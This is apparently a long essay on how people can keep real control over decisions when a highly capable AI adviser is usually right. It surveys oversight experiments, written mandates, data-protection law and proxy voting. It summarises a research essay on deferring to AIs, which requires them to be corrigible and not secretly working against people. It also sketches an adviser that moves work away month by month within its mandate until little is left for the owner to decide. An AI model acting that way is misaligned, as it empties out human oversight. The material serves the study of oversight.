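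Kokotajlo and his colleagues aren't confident that the delay would be a mistake, since even a trustworthy AI may not share people's goals or their attitude to risk. The furniture maker's adviser has no goals that conflict with hers, but it may be wrong about what she wants. Delaying 200 quotes a day to guard against that would ruin her, while taking a month to think about the workshop would cost her a month's savings.

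## Changing how advice is given

The furniture maker can't spend even fifteen minutes on every decision, but her adviser could give advice in a way that makes better use of the time she has. It could wait until she has written down her own answer, point out a problem without solving it, explain its reasons, argue both sides, or ask questions instead of making a recommendation. Researchers have tested most of these designs on people, usually judging them by how many answers people got right. By that standard, a design is worth having only if people who use it get more answers right than people who accept every recommendation, which is hard to achieve if the adviser is right 995 times in 1,000.

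### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make a person think before she sees or accepts the AI's answer. Hospitals had already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Their 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see its suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In a third, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. For comparison, other designs either showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately or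 offered no AI.

| | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success on the questions the AI got wrong, though people without AI still did much better on them. Over all questions, forcing made no measurable difference, so people must have lost about as much by resisting good suggestions as they gained by resisting bad ones. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that forcing lowered their success from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

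On those figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the adviser is wrong once in 200 recommendations, forcing would lower the furniture maker's accuracy by nearly five percentage points. We can't work out the exact loss in a furniture firm from a quiz about food, but a better adviser gives people more good advice that they might reject.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may not help an owner who has signed 200 recommendations while barely looking at them.

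Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the answer-first design on 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings and on 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three sets of ten. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

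Schlicker and colleagues predicted that judging first would help people catch the AI's mistakes, but it didn't. In the last ten recordings, people who judged first got 52% right, and people who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first helps.

The participants who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but they abandoned some of the right ones after seeing the AI's answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

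The last ten recordings are an odd test, because the AI was always wrong and the picture on the screen didn't match the sound. In the first ten, which are closer to the furniture maker's situation, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the participants who had its help were right 81% of the time. Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they would have done better to accept all of the AI's advice.

Judging first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve people's skills but would take extra time. It would also give the furniture maker a record of what she would have done alone, so she could see how often the adviser changed her mind.

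If the adviser knows far more about suppliers than she does, she might do better to write down what she wants from a supplier than to guess which one is best. Before she saw plans A, B and C, she could have written, for example, that fast delivery and her staff's welfare mattered equally to her. That would have made it easy to spot the adviser's assumption that speed mattered more. The participants in these two trials had no reason to write down what they wanted, because they all wanted the right answer.

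### Two judgements and a tie-break

Another approach is never to show the person the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
4. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

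Berger and colleagues tested the tree by simulation, so nobody actually followed its steps. They used ten existing datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. They calculated how accurate the tree would have been with every possible pair of people who had judged a case unaided, and compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

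The tree did better mainly because people often reject good advice that contradicts them. When a person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who judged independently as a tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

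These people were much more stubborn than the participants who listened to heart sounds, possibly because the AI in the heart study was advertised as 96% accurate.

The tree also takes more labour than ordinary advice, since it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for this job, so that a hospital's best diagnostician sees only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

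Their formula for the tree's accuracy shows what happens when the AI is far better than the people. Let *p* be the chance that each person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and suppose their mistakes are independent. Then

accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. The AI loses only when both people vote against it. The tree therefore beats the AI alone when the two people are more likely to be right together against a wrong AI than wrong together against a right one:

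*p*²(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)²*a*.

Two people can improve on the AI by overruling it only if the square of each person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. If each is right 80% of the time, each has odds of 4 to 1, so they can improve on an AI whose odds are below 16 to 1, an accuracy of about 94%. If the AI is right 99.5% of the time, the same two people will overrule it about 43 times in 1,000 cases and be right in only 3 of them. Real people probably do worse, because they tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases as the AI.

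One of the datasets came close to this situation. People had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. In three comparisons on this task, the tree did worse than people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation or a statement of its accuracy.

Even so, the tree requires every decision to have the support of at least one person who reached it without the AI, which a signature doesn't. If the furniture maker ran her firm this way, nobody could say that the adviser had decided everything. But unlike her rival, she would have to study all 200 questions again.

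The tree also needs a fixed set of answers, such as "normal" and "abnormal". If the adviser writes the list of plans, people voting independently still can't choose a plan it left out. A majority vote is also the wrong way to settle what the owner wants, because her foreman and the adviser could outvote her to close the workshop where her neighbours work.

### Pointing without prescribing

An adviser could alert the furniture maker to a problem and leave the solution to her. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues distinguish attention signals, which mark a decision as important, from action signals, which also recommend what to do. For the furniture maker, "look at the workshop's costs this week" would be an attention signal and "close the workshop" an action signal.

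Their article, which first appeared in INSEAD Knowledge, describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. The players played full games with and without help from a chess program. In some games, the program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical.

Players who were shown the best move usually played it, but then played worse on the next moves, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide. One admitted that they had become lazy and stopped calculating. Players who were told only that the moment was critical slowed down and thought. They improved less at that moment but also played better afterwards. Both groups did better than players without help.

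Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, and weaker players got less. So being told the move still helped more, even for experts. The harm came after the help stopped. A player who was shown the best move on every turn would never have to resume playing without help, and would beat anyone who chose their own moves.

The furniture maker can consult her adviser every day, so the chess result matters to her mainly for questions the adviser can't answer well, such as whether to sell the firm. If she has worked through the smaller problems the adviser pointed out, she should be better prepared for that decision.

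Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, identify another problem with advice from a much stronger player. The best move may be best only if the player receiving the advice follows it up perfectly, which she may be unable to do. They propose advice that takes account of what she is likely to do next. Similarly, the most profitable contract for the furniture firm might need the adviser's attention every hour. An owner who wants to keep making some decisions herself may be better off with a simpler contract.

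People can also learn from a stronger AI between decisions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) compared the moves of professional Go players before and after programs became better than any human. The players' decisions improved, even on moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. These players studied with the programs and then competed without them, whereas the furniture maker never has to make her decisions without her AI.

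An adviser might also shorten the list of options and let the person choose from what is left. According to Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, experts who used such systems to classify things did better than experts or the AI alone. They extend the method to sequences of decisions. But if the AI is nearly always right, the list that produces the fewest mistakes will usually have one option on it. The furniture maker never saw plan D because the options had been narrowed in the same way, although in these systems the designers intend the list to be short.

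Many people would prefer an AI not to give them a recommendation. Wiesenfeld and Nov, in *Autonomy or Guidance*, asked people what kind of advice they wanted about health and money. People favoured information and a recommendation from a human expert, but only information from an AI. If the furniture adviser gave only information, it would list each supplier's prices and late deliveries without recommending one.

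These preferences are about imagined designs, and people tend to use an answer when one is available. Shaw and Nave's participants could have ignored their chatbot but consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Giving only information also leaves the reasoning to the owner, when the adviser may be much better at it. McLaughlin and Spiess had a different reason for withholding some recommendations. They wanted to spare people the penalty for disagreeing with the advice.

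### Reasons that persuade

If the adviser does recommend something, it seems obvious that it should say why, so that the owner can check whether its reasons are sound and whether she shares them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do with such reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose.

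Seventy-two experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries on improving access to health care, deciding whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

The effect of the rationale depended on whether the grounds for failing an entry were factual or a matter of judgement. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, people working alone failed it 59% of the time, and people with AI did so about 80% of the time, with or without the rationale. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, people working alone failed 24% of the entries that GPT-4 recommended failing. People who saw only the recommendation failed 44%, and those who also saw the rationale failed 56%. Experts were as easily swayed as the other volunteers.

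So the reasons had their largest effect on the questions where a person's own judgement might have mattered most. A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that both groups with AI chose better entries than people working alone, but that the reasons did not improve choices further. The reasons may also have led people to reject unusual entries with high potential, though the evidence is tentative.

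The rationales were plausible arguments for GPT-4's verdicts, not a record of how it reached them. An aligned adviser might give truer reasons, but the furniture maker often couldn't tell them from reasons that were only well worded.

The kind of explanation also affects how often people follow bad advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations 62% of the time when the AI gave no explanation. The rate was almost the same when the AI listed the features behind its answer, but rose to 71% when it predicted how things would turn out. "Closing the workshop will save £8,000 a year" may persuade the furniture maker more than a list of the costs, even if the recommendation is equally bad.

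Even a perfectly rational person may follow advice that is less accurate than her own investigation would be, because investigating takes effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a model in which advice can make her final decision worse only when there are more than two possibilities for what is true. Advice that is easier to interpret is easier to use, but it can also lead her to skip an investigation that would have been valuable. As in Athey and colleagues' model of a firm, the harm comes from AI that is good enough to discourage effort but not good enough to replace it. If the adviser could tell her everything relevant, skipping the investigation would not make her decision worse.

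### Advocates on each side

Courts don't usually ask one neutral expert to investigate both sides of a case. *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, offers a reason. Suppose the furniture maker could expand the workshop, close it or leave it alone, and she pays an investigator only if his findings lead her to make a change. Once he finds good evidence for closing it, he stops looking, because good evidence for expanding it would cancel that out and cost him his fee. If she hires one person to argue for expanding and another to argue for closing, each has a reason to keep looking for evidence.

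This argument depends on people needing payment to make an effort. An aligned AI adviser doesn't need payment, so it could look for evidence on both sides by itself. But rival advisers might also help a person judge arguments she couldn't have produced, and AI researchers have tested this.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages in support. People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without this help. Unlike most of the other designs, this one was meant for advisers that know much more than the person they advise.

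Debate was also meant for advisers that people can't trust. In a related experiment with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one expert. But that expert had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges would probably have done better than in either case with an honest expert who had read the story and simply gave the answer. The furniture maker already has an adviser like that, so a debate about which timber will warp would mostly give her more to read.

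A debate might be more useful to her if the two advisers disagreed about what matters. One could look for the best plan for fast delivery and the other for the best plan for her staff. The second would have found plan D. Many of the people in Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' experiment seemed to want something like this, since they most often chose an adviser that shared their values but disagreed with their decision.

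There is some evidence that having an AI argue against a recommendation helps. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that an AI "devil's advocate" could help groups rely more appropriately on another AI's advice when discussing it. But the devil's advocate has to be able to come up with the objection. If both advisers run on the same model, both may miss that the neighbours want to go on working together. The owner may also side with whichever adviser argues more fluently.

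### What accuracy leaves out

In most of these trials, the researchers know the right answer and count how often people reach it. If the AI is usually right, people can raise their scores only by agreeing with it more, unless they have information it lacks. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, for example, all the advice was correct, so a doctor who accepted it without looking at the X-rays would have got a perfect score. The doctors were most accurate when the advice came from an AI and included marks on the image.

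The furniture maker knows some things that her adviser doesn't. She may have noticed that a supplier's son, who will soon take over, is careless. A design that gets her to use information like this can improve the firm's results, and an accuracy trial can show the improvement. But she could also tell the adviser about the son. As the adviser learns more of what she knows, the case for her judgement on grounds of accuracy gets weaker, and it disappears if the adviser ends up knowing everything relevant.

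*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures how much people gain or lose by relying on advice, which is an improvement on counting how often they accept it. A person who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice scores better than one who accepts everything. But somebody still has to decide what each result is worth. Researchers running an experiment usually set the same payoffs for everyone, whereas in the furniture firm, the adviser might be wrong about why the owner prefers one result to another.

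*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment involving that kind of reason. Participants acting as lenders received an AI's predictions of who would repay. When an explanation revealed that the AI marked down borrowers who were not white or were female, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Those overrides were mistakes if scored by profit, but the participants hadn't necessarily misjudged anyone's chance of repaying. Many had presumably decided they would rather earn less than discriminate.

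This is better evidence for explanations than any of the accuracy results, because the explanation revealed something people could object to that the recommendation alone had hidden. Such an explanation would be useful even if the adviser predicted repayment perfectly. But when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were purely financial or left out the borrowers' race and sex, which suggests that people didn't want to know how race and sex figured in the predictions they profited from. The furniture maker might similarly prefer not to read the paragraph about her neighbours.

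Some researchers ask people whether they feel in control. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared an aid that helps people test their own hypotheses with one that gives only the AI's explanations. People who used the hypothesis aid made slightly better forecasts. Their error on a standard measure was 0.267, against 0.295 for those with explanations only. Participants also rated their agreement that they felt in control of the decision. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions with AI recommendations. Those who received detailed reasons reported slightly less autonomy (an average rating of 3.73) than those who received hardly any (3.84).

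Such ratings matter to people who have to work with these systems, but they can't show who decides. Ben could feel entirely in control while his adviser followed the wishes of a typical owner rather than his own. The students who read detailed reasons may have felt less free because they noticed how much the AI had already worked out. If so, they understood their position better than the other students did.

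AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* reports that a Harvard centre that includes Buçinca and Gajos aims to build systems that support workers' long-term competence, autonomy and sense of meaning as well as immediate results. These long-term goals are closer to what the furniture maker stands to lose. But competence is different from control, because a very competent owner could follow a plan that she would have rejected if she had seen the alternative.

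To test control, a trial would have to give people different aims, or find out what their aims were, and then check whether different aims led to different decisions. This would measure value sensitivity as well as the detection rate. A design could do well on value sensitivity without making anyone more accurate. If two owners with different aims faced the same facts and one chose plan A while the other chose plan D, both could be right.

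### Questions instead of answers

Philosophers have argued about a similar choice for moral advice. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser". Its user would tell it which moral principles she accepts, and it would use its greater knowledge, speed and consistency to work out which option fits them best. If she cared most about workers' welfare, it would tell her which supplier treats its workers well. This would resemble Ana's arrangement, in which the adviser works out what to recommend but her values affect the recommendation.

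Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that this would leave the user with too little to do. Once she had supplied her principles, she would only have to accept or reject the results, so she wouldn't get better at moral thinking and might never examine the principles themselves. They proposed a Socratic assistant, which would ask her questions and let her reach her own conclusion. It might ask what evidence she has for a claim, what she means by "fair", or whether she would accept the same argument from somebody she disliked.

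Neither proposal came with trial results. Savulescu and Giubilini can reply that people have limited time, and that someone who knows what she values may reasonably want help acting on it rather than a lesson. The furniture maker might not want to answer questions about fairness before every order of varnish, even if she would enjoy them once a year.

Questions are also a poor way to pass on facts. If the adviser knows that a varnish gives off harmful fumes, it should say so. Asking her what she thinks the fumes might do would waste her time and could endanger her staff. As the adviser learns more about suppliers, timber and prices, it has less reason to ask her about them.

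The adviser has more reason to ask about her wishes, because it can't learn from a better forecast which result she would prefer. It might not need to ask much. Among the four delivery plans, plan D scores four points lower than plan A on speed but five points higher on staff welfare, so any owner whose weight on speed is below 5/9 (about 0.56) would prefer D to A. Any such owner would also prefer D to B and C. The adviser therefore didn't need to know her exact weights. It could have asked whether she would accept slower deliveries to spare her staff the night shifts, and ranked D first if she said yes.

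She could answer that in a minute without knowing anything about logistics, and her answer would have changed the firm more than her signature on plan A did. Of the designs, asking about aims therefore loses the least value as the adviser improves, because even an adviser that perfectly predicted the consequences of all four plans would still need her answer.

The adviser would still be choosing what to ask. "Would you sacrifice your customers to make life easier for the night shift?" is about the same trade-off but invites the opposite answer. An aligned adviser wouldn't slant a question on purpose, but it may do so by accident if it already believes that speed matters most to her. It also won't ask about a consequence it doesn't know she cares about. The question about night shifts would not have revealed that she wants her twelve neighbours to keep working together. To find that out, the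 adviser would have to ask what else about the workshop matters to her and give her time to think.

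## Choosing which decisions people keep, and testing that they make them

The furniture maker could answer questions about her aims once, in writing, and stop approving individual orders. Her written mandate would set out what she wants, what the adviser may not do, and which cases it must bring to her. Owners have long given such mandates to managers they trust.

According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects organisations whose AI agents handle personal data to choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

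### A mandate for the furniture firm

Suppose she writes this:

1. Keep the firm solvent. Beyond that, give fast delivery and my staff's welfare equal weight.
2. Do not spend more than £5,000 on one order, sign anything that lasts longer than a year, or give another AI system powers that its task doesn't need.
3. Ask me before you close or move a workshop, dismiss anyone, or do anything that would cost more than £2,000 to undo.
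4. Send me a monthly list of what you decided, with the hardest choices at the top.
5. This mandate ends after six months unless I rewrite it.

The rule about other AI systems comes from *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. It would let agents do routine, reversible work under standing permissions and require a person's approval where the stakes are high.

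If 194 of the firm's 200 daily decisions fall within the mandate, six reach her. Studying those six for fifteen minutes each takes an hour and a half, while studying all 200 would take 50 hours. Clause 1 would also have changed the firm more than her 200 signatures did, because it corrects the mistake that hid plan D. D scores highest when speed and welfare count equally.

The adviser still has a lot to interpret. It can't tell from the word "welfare" that she wants her twelve neighbours to go on working together. It has to judge whether a one-year contract that renews itself lasts longer than a year, and whether three monthly orders of £4,000 are really one order of £12,000. An aligned adviser might split an order to save storage space, even though it wouldn't split one to avoid asking her.

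Small steps are harder to guard against. Suppose the adviser moves 5% of the remaining work at the neighbours' workshop to a cheaper site each month. Each move is easy to undo and within the mandate, but after a year the workshop has only 54% of its original work (0.95¹²). When the adviser finally asks whether to close it, she has little left to decide. She could have told the adviser to ask her if the work fell below 80% of its starting level, which would have happened in the fifth month, but she would have had to foresee the problem.

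A spending limit like £5,000 leaves little to interpretation, but she may care more about a £4,000 order than a £40,000 one. The instruction "Ask me about anything I would mind" covers the right cases, but the adviser has to guess which they are.

Tomašev and colleagues want systems to require more thought from people when the AI is uncertain. That wouldn't help if the AI was confident in a wrong guess. They also suggest breaking up any task whose result is too subjective to verify until each part can be verified. This works for finding a supplier who delivers within ten days, but no set of verifiable parts settles whether someone should retire.

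### Grounds for keeping a decision

The owner could keep the decisions whose answers would change under some aims she might plausibly hold. Keeping every decision that involves her values would be too broad a rule, because nearly all of them do. She should keep the choice between plans A and D, because the answer changes when her weight on speed crosses 5/9, which is close to her actual weight of 0.5. She can delegate the decision to fix the leaking roof, because no plausible aims would make her leave it leaking.

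The fact that a decision can't be undone is a weaker reason for her to make it than it seems. If nobody can remove a preservative from timber once it has soaked in, she should want the best chemist to choose it, and that may be the adviser. Tomašev and colleagues are right to want stricter controls on irreversible acts such as deleting a database, since mistakes there do more harm. But higher stakes are a reason for more checking, perhaps by somebody else, and a reason for her to decide only if the choice also depends on what she wants.

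Some choices can be reversed but still constrain her later decisions. She could cancel a ten-year exclusive contract with a hotel chain by paying a fee, but until she did, every decision about what to make would have to fit the contract. She would be deciding for her older self, who may want something else, and perhaps for her daughter.

Paul Christiano, who hopes AIs can compete on people's behalf while they deliberate, said in an exchange with Wei Dai that he was most inclined to respond to bad deliberation with "paternalistic" limits on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make easier. He thought most of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a poor view. For example, an owner might order an AI to always put speed first in running her firm, and to ignore her if she later changed her mind. An AI might be able to follow that order forever, which no human manager could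 do.

Christiano gave no list of the commitments he would restrict, and a ban would block some useful ones. The two furniture makers got stuck in their race because neither could make a promise the other could rely on. A time limit might be a reasonable compromise. If AIs could enforce a promise for only five years, the two owners could stop racing for that long and then decide whether to renew it.

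She also has reason to keep decisions about the adviser itself. Replacing it, or raising its spending limit from £5,000 to £20,000, may cost nothing and be easy to reverse, yet it affects every decision that follows. Even if an aligned adviser wouldn't favour a successor out of self-interest, it could wrongly believe that she puts speed first, and then a successor with the same belief would look like a good match. Suppose each replacement has a 2% chance of introducing a misunderstanding that nobody corrects. The chance of at least one after ten replacements is about 18%. Even if she is a poor judge of AI systems, she can give a new one her old decisions and see whether it understands why she made them.

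### Handing over nearly everything

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny would eventually let AIs choose their own successors. Their essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), considers having AIs do virtually all the work of building better AIs, managing outside dangers and setting strategy. They are mostly planning for an emergency in which AI advances too fast for people to keep up. They say deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and they would much rather have more time.

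The essay sets demanding conditions for the AIs. They must not be secretly working against people, which the essay mostly assumes somebody has already ensured. They must be *corrigible*, meaning they accept correction and shutdown through an agreed human channel. They must be able to do the technical work, and must stay aligned through projects that would take people years or decades. Because thousands of copies will be working together at high speed, they must also avoid talking one another into delusions.

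Even if all these conditions hold, the AIs could still have poor judgement, so Greenblatt and Stastny also require competence on questions whose answers people can't easily check, such as which line of safety research is promising, when to build a more capable system, and how to reason about philosophical problems that affect the plan. The AIs must be wise enough to do well with little or no feedback, and must also use that wisdom for people's benefit.

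The essay's rough target is the judgement of top human experts. Those experts disagree sharply, but Greenblatt and Stastny think this is tolerable. Poor judgement within the range of sensible experts, they argue, might make the work several times slower without ruining it. They also hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough for each generation of AIs to make the next one wiser and better aligned. They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

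Testing for this kind of judgement is hard. People could ask an AI to rediscover results it hasn't seen, in a field where experts can mark its work, or to reproduce unpublished research. They could weaken the supervision during training and see how much worse the AI behaves. They could run a trial project a fifth as long as the real one. But checking several years' worth of conceptual work may take people months or years, and if their own judgement is poor, they may choose an AI that imitates it.

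Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how the Earth should be governed. They accept that AIs will face smaller questions of value along the way, including how persuasively they may lobby a government. The answers could narrow the long-run choice before people get to it. Greenblatt and Stastny allow for AIs to consult people, and for people to keep control of strategy for a while if the AIs are good at everything else. They don't say who would notice that a technical question had become a question of values.

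### What the law counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The right belongs to the person affected by the decision, so the furniture maker can't use it against her own adviser. A job applicant could use it against her if she rejected him because the adviser preferred the second candidate.

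Her signature might not protect her. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without actually influencing them. The guidelines require oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The AEPD adds that she needs enough time. A reviewer with 100 reports of 100 pages each to check in a working day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

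If an owner can overrule the AI but never does, her record doesn't show whether she has any influence on the decisions. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Constant agreement doesn't prove that her review is a token one, but she would need evidence of her reasoning.

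The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court disagreed. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't.

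On this reasoning, an adviser that scores job applicants may already have made the decision when the owner signs. The court came close to describing a principal who could overrule but never does, because it considered what usually follows from the score instead of who had the right to ignore it. But its test has the same weakness as the agreement rate, since a banker who investigated every low score and found each one justified would produce the same pattern of refusals as one who simply deferred. The case also involved separate companies, and the gap that worried the court would be smaller if the furniture firm both ran the adviser and made the hire.

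Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of the rule, a general ban, with a more permissive system built on safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant facts, and be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the reviewer must do this for every decision about a person.

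The owner who signs without reading also fails this test, although she could have overruled everything. Ana fails too if her values reach the decision only through instructions she gave beforehand, because the ICO doesn't count designing a system as involvement in its later decisions. Ben, who catches most factual mistakes, would probably pass, even though his adviser works from somebody else's values. The legal test is whether a person assessed the applicant's case, which is what the applicant needs, not whether the owner got the firm she wanted.

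The guidance recognises that people make some decisions in advance. If a business decides which payment cards to accept, software that rejects other cards is only applying that human decision. Software that evaluates a tenant's history and predicts whether he will be a risk is making its own decision. The same distinction applies to the furniture maker's mandate. When the adviser follows "Never spend more than £5,000", it applies a decision she has already made, whereas "give speed and welfare equal weight" requires the adviser to make a judgement.

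Requiring a review every time may also encourage the habit it is meant to prevent. An owner who has to assess 200 cases a day will glance at all of them, but she might do more good by studying the ten that matter most. The new British law gives employers a more honest alternative. They can admit that a process lacks meaningful human involvement and apply the safeguards for automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's approach may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO's statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

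Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. An owner who never overrules the AI could satisfy most of this, because the article is mainly about what she is able to do. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reads it more strictly, as requiring oversight of substance and not just procedure. Recruitment systems can fall under these rules even if a person formally makes the final choice. The duties for such high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how regulators will treat a working override that nobody uses.

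### Investors who vote as advised

Investment funds faced this problem before AI. A large fund may hold shares in thousands of companies, and each company asks it to vote on directors, executive pay and sometimes mergers. Many funds pay a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis, to study the proposals and recommend votes. Some let the adviser's software fill in and submit their votes automatically, which critics call "robovoting".

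Iliev and Lowry (2015), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds with more to gain from doing their own research relied on it less, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, estimated ISS's influence by using a cut-off in its guidelines to compare companies that were otherwise alike. A negative recommendation on executive pay lowered shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points, so ISS had a good deal of the real authority over votes that the funds formally controlled.

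Even so, a fund that always follows its adviser may have decided for itself how to vote. Proxy advisers also apply custom policies that clients write themselves. A fund whose policy is to oppose any director who misses a quarter of board meetings can follow every recommendation while its own rules determine its votes. Another fund with the same agreement rate may have accepted the adviser's standard policy without reading it. The two funds differ in the same way as Ana and Ben.

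American regulation helped create the habit of following outside voting recommendations. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required investment managers to adopt policies for voting in their clients' interest. It accepted that managers could address a conflict of interest by following an independent third party's recommendations under a policy set in advance. Critics argued that this made outsourcing the safe choice. In 2019 the SEC reminded managers that they still had a duty to vote in their clients' interest, and suggested that they check a sample of the pre-filled votes before submitting them and examine contested questions more closely. It added guidance on automatic voting in 2020 and withdrew that guidance in 2022.

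Sampling can show whether the adviser followed the policy, but not whether the fund's clients would have chosen that policy. Proxy advisers are an imperfect comparison for AI because they have commercial interests of their own, and ISS also sells services to the companies it assesses. AI may soon do some of their work. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers and use its own AI platform to help with its American votes.

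### Four ways to audit a principal

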